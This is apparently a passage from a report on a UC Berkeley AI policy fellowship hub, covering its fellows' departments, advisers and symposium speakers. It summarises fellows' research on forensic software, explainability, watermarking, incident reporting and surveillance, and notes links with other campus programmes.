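Zhouyan Liu, a master's student in the first cohort, described his work in an ExecutiveBiz interview, *AI Researcher Zhouyan Liu on Automated Technology Misuse, Digital Surveillance*. The Hub had taken him on as a graduate student researcher, and he planned to write an academic article on digital surveillance and to make policy recommendations for the public or for officials. The Hub added the recommendations to what was otherwise ordinary graduate work. If other fellows had the same brief, each should have produced a paper and something a policymaker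 could use, but few visibly did.

### The fellows' departments

One department, electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS), supplied at least ten of the 18 fellows.

| Cohort | EECS | Other or unstated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Micah Carroll, Angela Jin | Zhouyan Liu ("social sciences side"); Alexander Asemota, Zoe Kahn and Cedric Whitney (unstated) |
| 2023–24 | Marwa Abdulhai, Jessica Dai, Ritwik Gupta, Christian Ikeokwu, Guru Vamsi Policharla | Janiya Peters (School of Information) |
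| 2024–25 | Syomantak Chaudhuri, Jaiden Fairoze, Ezinne Nwankwo | Mengyu Han (public policy), Audrey Mitchell (law), Laura Pathak (social welfare) |

The first row is partly inference, because CITRIS didn't list departments when it announced that cohort. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, which Jin wrote with Abebe, Hardt and others, lists Jin under EECS. Carroll was almost certainly in EECS too, since two computer scientists supervised his doctorate.

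The Hub called itself interdisciplinary, and in its 2024 annual report CITRIS described the newest fellows, the third cohort, as coming from "a broad range of disciplines from electrical engineering to social welfare". That was true, although half of the cohort came from EECS. The second cohort was less varied, with five of its six fellows coming from one department.

The Hub looks more varied when judged by research topic. According to CITRIS's *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium*, the second cohort's subjects included cryptography for auditing AI, artists' resistance to image generators, and computer vision for disaster response. Nwankwo, a computer scientist, gave advice on using data-driven tools in social services. The Hub seems to have been better at getting computer scientists to work on social and legal questions than at recruiting people trained in those fields. It may simply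 have had more applicants from EECS, but neither centre has published application figures.

### Advisers and symposium speakers

The Hub's 11 unnamed faculty advisers may have been the fellows' own supervisors, in which case some must have supervised more than one fellow, or they may have been a separate group of mentors. Apart from Carroll's supervisors at CHAI, the most likely advisers are Niloufar Salehi, who supervises Jin, and Sanjam Garg, who supervised Fairoze. Salehi is the more likely of the two because she also gave a keynote at the Hub's 2024 symposium.

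All five symposium keynote speakers named in notices from CITRIS and the Policy Lab held a Berkeley post or fellowship. Three were Stuart Russell, Ken Goldberg and Salehi. The others were Pamela Samuelson, a law professor who spoke in 2023, and Gideon Lichfield, who spoke in 2025. Policymakers attended the 2025 event, according to the CITRIS Policy Lab, so the fellows did have an audience from outside Berkeley.

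### Angela Jin on forensic software

Jin's research is the easiest to trace from supervisor to published paper. Her website lists the Hub's fellowship among her past sources of support. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. They asked how defenders challenge software the government uses to help convict people, such as facial recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples.

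DNA programs of this kind compare two hypotheses, for example that the defendant and two unknown people left the sample, or that three unknown people did. The program estimates how probable the DNA evidence would be under each hypothesis and divides the first probability by the second to get a likelihood ratio. Defenders told Jin and Salehi that jurors mistake this ratio for a measure of certainty. Suppose the ratio is 10,000, but 100,000 other people could equally well have left the sample and nothing else points to the defendant. The odds that he contributed are then about one to ten, a probability of roughly 9%.

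The laboratory's analyst chooses the hypotheses, and some defenders wanted to rerun the program with hypotheses that fitted the case better. They also looked for bug reports, or for tests under conditions like those in their case, and sometimes found that none existed.

Several interviewees said that prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the software closely. This could be the best result for the client, but it left the defender with nothing to use in the next client's case. Police often treat a facial recognition match as a lead rather than as evidence, and judges tend to think the defence has no right to contest leads, even though a match can strongly influence whom the police arrest.

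Jin and Salehi call for independent testing of such software before the government uses it in criminal cases. They also recommend that laws on forensic software take account of results that influence a case but never become formal evidence. This second recommendation is persuasive, because a law limited to evidence would miss much of how police use facial recognition. Their account of jurors is weaker, since it comes from defence lawyers and the people who work with them, not from jurors.

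The interview study acknowledges support from the Hub and the National Science Foundation. Jin was already working on the subject before the Hub's first fellows began. Her paper with Abebe, Rebecca Wexler of Berkeley's law school and others, on testing the same kind of software, came out in 2022. There is no sign so far that a legislature or court has acted on the interview study, and much of its advice is for researchers who design and test software.

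### Other fellows' research

Alexander Asemota's white paper, *Improving the Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, is the clearest example of what the Hub was set up to do. It is about counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed an automated decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that its system would have approved the loan if they had earned $5,000 more. Asemota found that companies seldom use such explanations, partly because of a gap between research on the methods and their application. He advises companies to compare the changes a system suggests with observed data, because the system might otherwise recommend a change that hardly anyone in the applicant's position could make.

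Asemota's paper has separate recommendations for regulators and lawmakers, although there is no evidence that a regulator has adopted his advice. CLTC published the paper, and he thanks the Hub for funding it through both of its host centres. This ties the paper to the Hub much more strongly than a shared affiliation would.

Jaiden Fairoze's research has a looser connection with the Hub. He works on watermarks, hidden patterns that a company can build into its model's output so that people can recognise it later. Many watermarks can only be detected with a secret key, so outsiders have to rely on whoever holds it. Fairoze wanted a watermark that anyone could detect but only the company could create, because a forger could make a person's own writing look like the output of the company's model.

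His doctoral dissertation, *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI* (Fairoze, 2026), presents the first watermark for language models with both properties. Images are harder, because a watermark also has to survive changes such as cropping or compression. Fairoze shows that an image watermark could in principle be both robust and publicly checkable. It would require a model that gives an image nearly the same numerical description after someone edits it, even when an attacker is trying to fool the model. He concludes that current machine learning cannot produce such a model. If he is right, a law requiring robust, publicly checkable watermarks on AI images would demand something companies cannot yet build.

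That is a useful result for lawmakers, but the Hub can claim little credit for the underlying research. Fairoze, Garg and others first posted *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) about a year before Fairoze's fellowship began. In the acknowledgements, he and Garg list support from the US Air Force and several companies and foundations, but not from the Hub. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists a 2025 paper of his on the difficulty of making such watermarks robust. The Hub probably helped him explain this research to policymakers, which he did at its 2025 symposium.

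Mengyu Han, a master's student in public policy, studied how to collect reports of AI incidents, cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Regulators need such reports to base rules on what has gone wrong, and collecting them only from news stories would miss failures that companies keep private. The Policy Lab's account of the 2025 symposium describes the project in one line. Han does not appear to have published a paper on it, so there are no findings to assess and no way to tell whether anyone used the work.

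Liu told ExecutiveBiz that an authoritarian government needs a strong police force to put down protests, but that a police force that is too strong can threaten the rulers. He argued that AI surveillance, combined with informal control by local authorities, could let a government suppress protest without that risk. It could also give rulers the information about public discontent that democracies get from elections and a free press. The argument is plausible, but officials who controlled the surveillance system might become as dangerous to the rulers as the police. It is unclear whether Liu finished the article and the recommendations he planned.

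In a short 2026 retrospective, CITRIS says the fellows "helped to embed technical defense into national policy", but it does not name the policy or the fellow. This is the strongest claim either centre has made for the Hub's influence, and the work of Jin, Asemota, Fairoze, Han and Liu does not obviously support it. CITRIS may be referring to another fellow, since Gupta and Policharla, among others, worked on different subjects.

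Abdulhai, who was a Hub fellow, has finished her doctorate and is a 2026–27 fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to the center's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows*. She plans to study how people can keep control when AI systems negotiate or write for them.

### The UC Berkeley Tech Policy Fellows

The UC Berkeley Tech Policy Fellows programme had the closest tie to the Hub of Berkeley's other programmes, because the CITRIS Policy Lab helped to run both. Its first fellows joined in March 2023. The programme is for scholars and professionals, who do not have to live in Berkeley, whereas the Hub took only Berkeley graduate students. It was also much larger, with 25 fellows in 2024–25, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab announces new cohort of tech policy fellows*. They worked in groups on subjects such as content moderation, human rights and AI in public services.

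The Policy Lab partnered with the Goldman School of Public Policy and the School of Information on the programme. CITRIS does not list CLTC as a partner, so the programme was linked to the Hub mainly through the Policy Lab.

Lichfield's keynote at the 2025 symposium is the best evidence of contact between the two groups of fellows. Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, was a Tech Policy Fellow that year, in the group on public services. The Tech Policy Fellows presented their research at their own event, the *Tech Policy Fellows Project Showcase* at UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week. CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Fellowship Application* promised applicants contact with Berkeley students, so the Tech Policy Fellows may well have met the Hub's fellows. No joint paper or project seems to have followed.

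### The public policy, law and business schools

One of the Hub's fellows, Han, came from the Goldman School, which also employed Nonnecke. The school's documented joint work was with the CITRIS Policy Lab. It included the Tech Policy Fellows and a database of Section 230 bills, which the lab launched with the schools of information, journalism, law and public policy. The Hub had no documented part in the database.

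Berkeley's law school took part in the Hub through individuals. Audrey Mitchell, a law student in the third cohort, studied safeguards for the use of AI in legal proceedings, and Samuelson gave the closing keynote in 2023. Nonnecke held positions at both the Hub and the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology. In January 2023 the Policy Lab helped launch the Artificial Intelligence, Platforms, and Society Project, which CITRIS called an independent forum on the responsible development and use of AI. The law center was probably the other founder, given Nonnecke's position there, but CITRIS didn't name another founder in its summary of the launch.

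The Hub's list of collaborators also includes the College of Engineering and the School of Information, but it does not reliably show who took part. The School of Social Welfare is not listed, although Pathak, a doctoral student there, spent a year as a fellow and studied how to involve people affected by AI in its development.

The Hub's link with the Haas School of Business is weaker still. Nonnecke co-wrote a guide to generative AI for organisations that came from Haas and the Berkeley AI Research Lab, but she wrote on many subjects outside her role at the Hub. CITRIS publicised the guide without mentioning the Hub in its summary.

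### Berkeley AI Risk

Berkeley AI Risk is a community of faculty and students who hold talks and a reading group on the dangers of AI. Will Fithian, a statistician, and Wes Holliday, a philosopher, organise it. Its members discuss, for instance, whether people will gradually lose control as AI takes over more roles in society, and whether countries could agree not to develop autonomous, generally intelligent systems, as they have with human cloning.

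No fellow, adviser or director of the Hub is known to have taken part, and the two have no known joint event or publication. The community lists more than 40 campus units, from economics to music, with scholars who are concerned about AI risk. The list includes CITRIS but not CLTC or the Hub.
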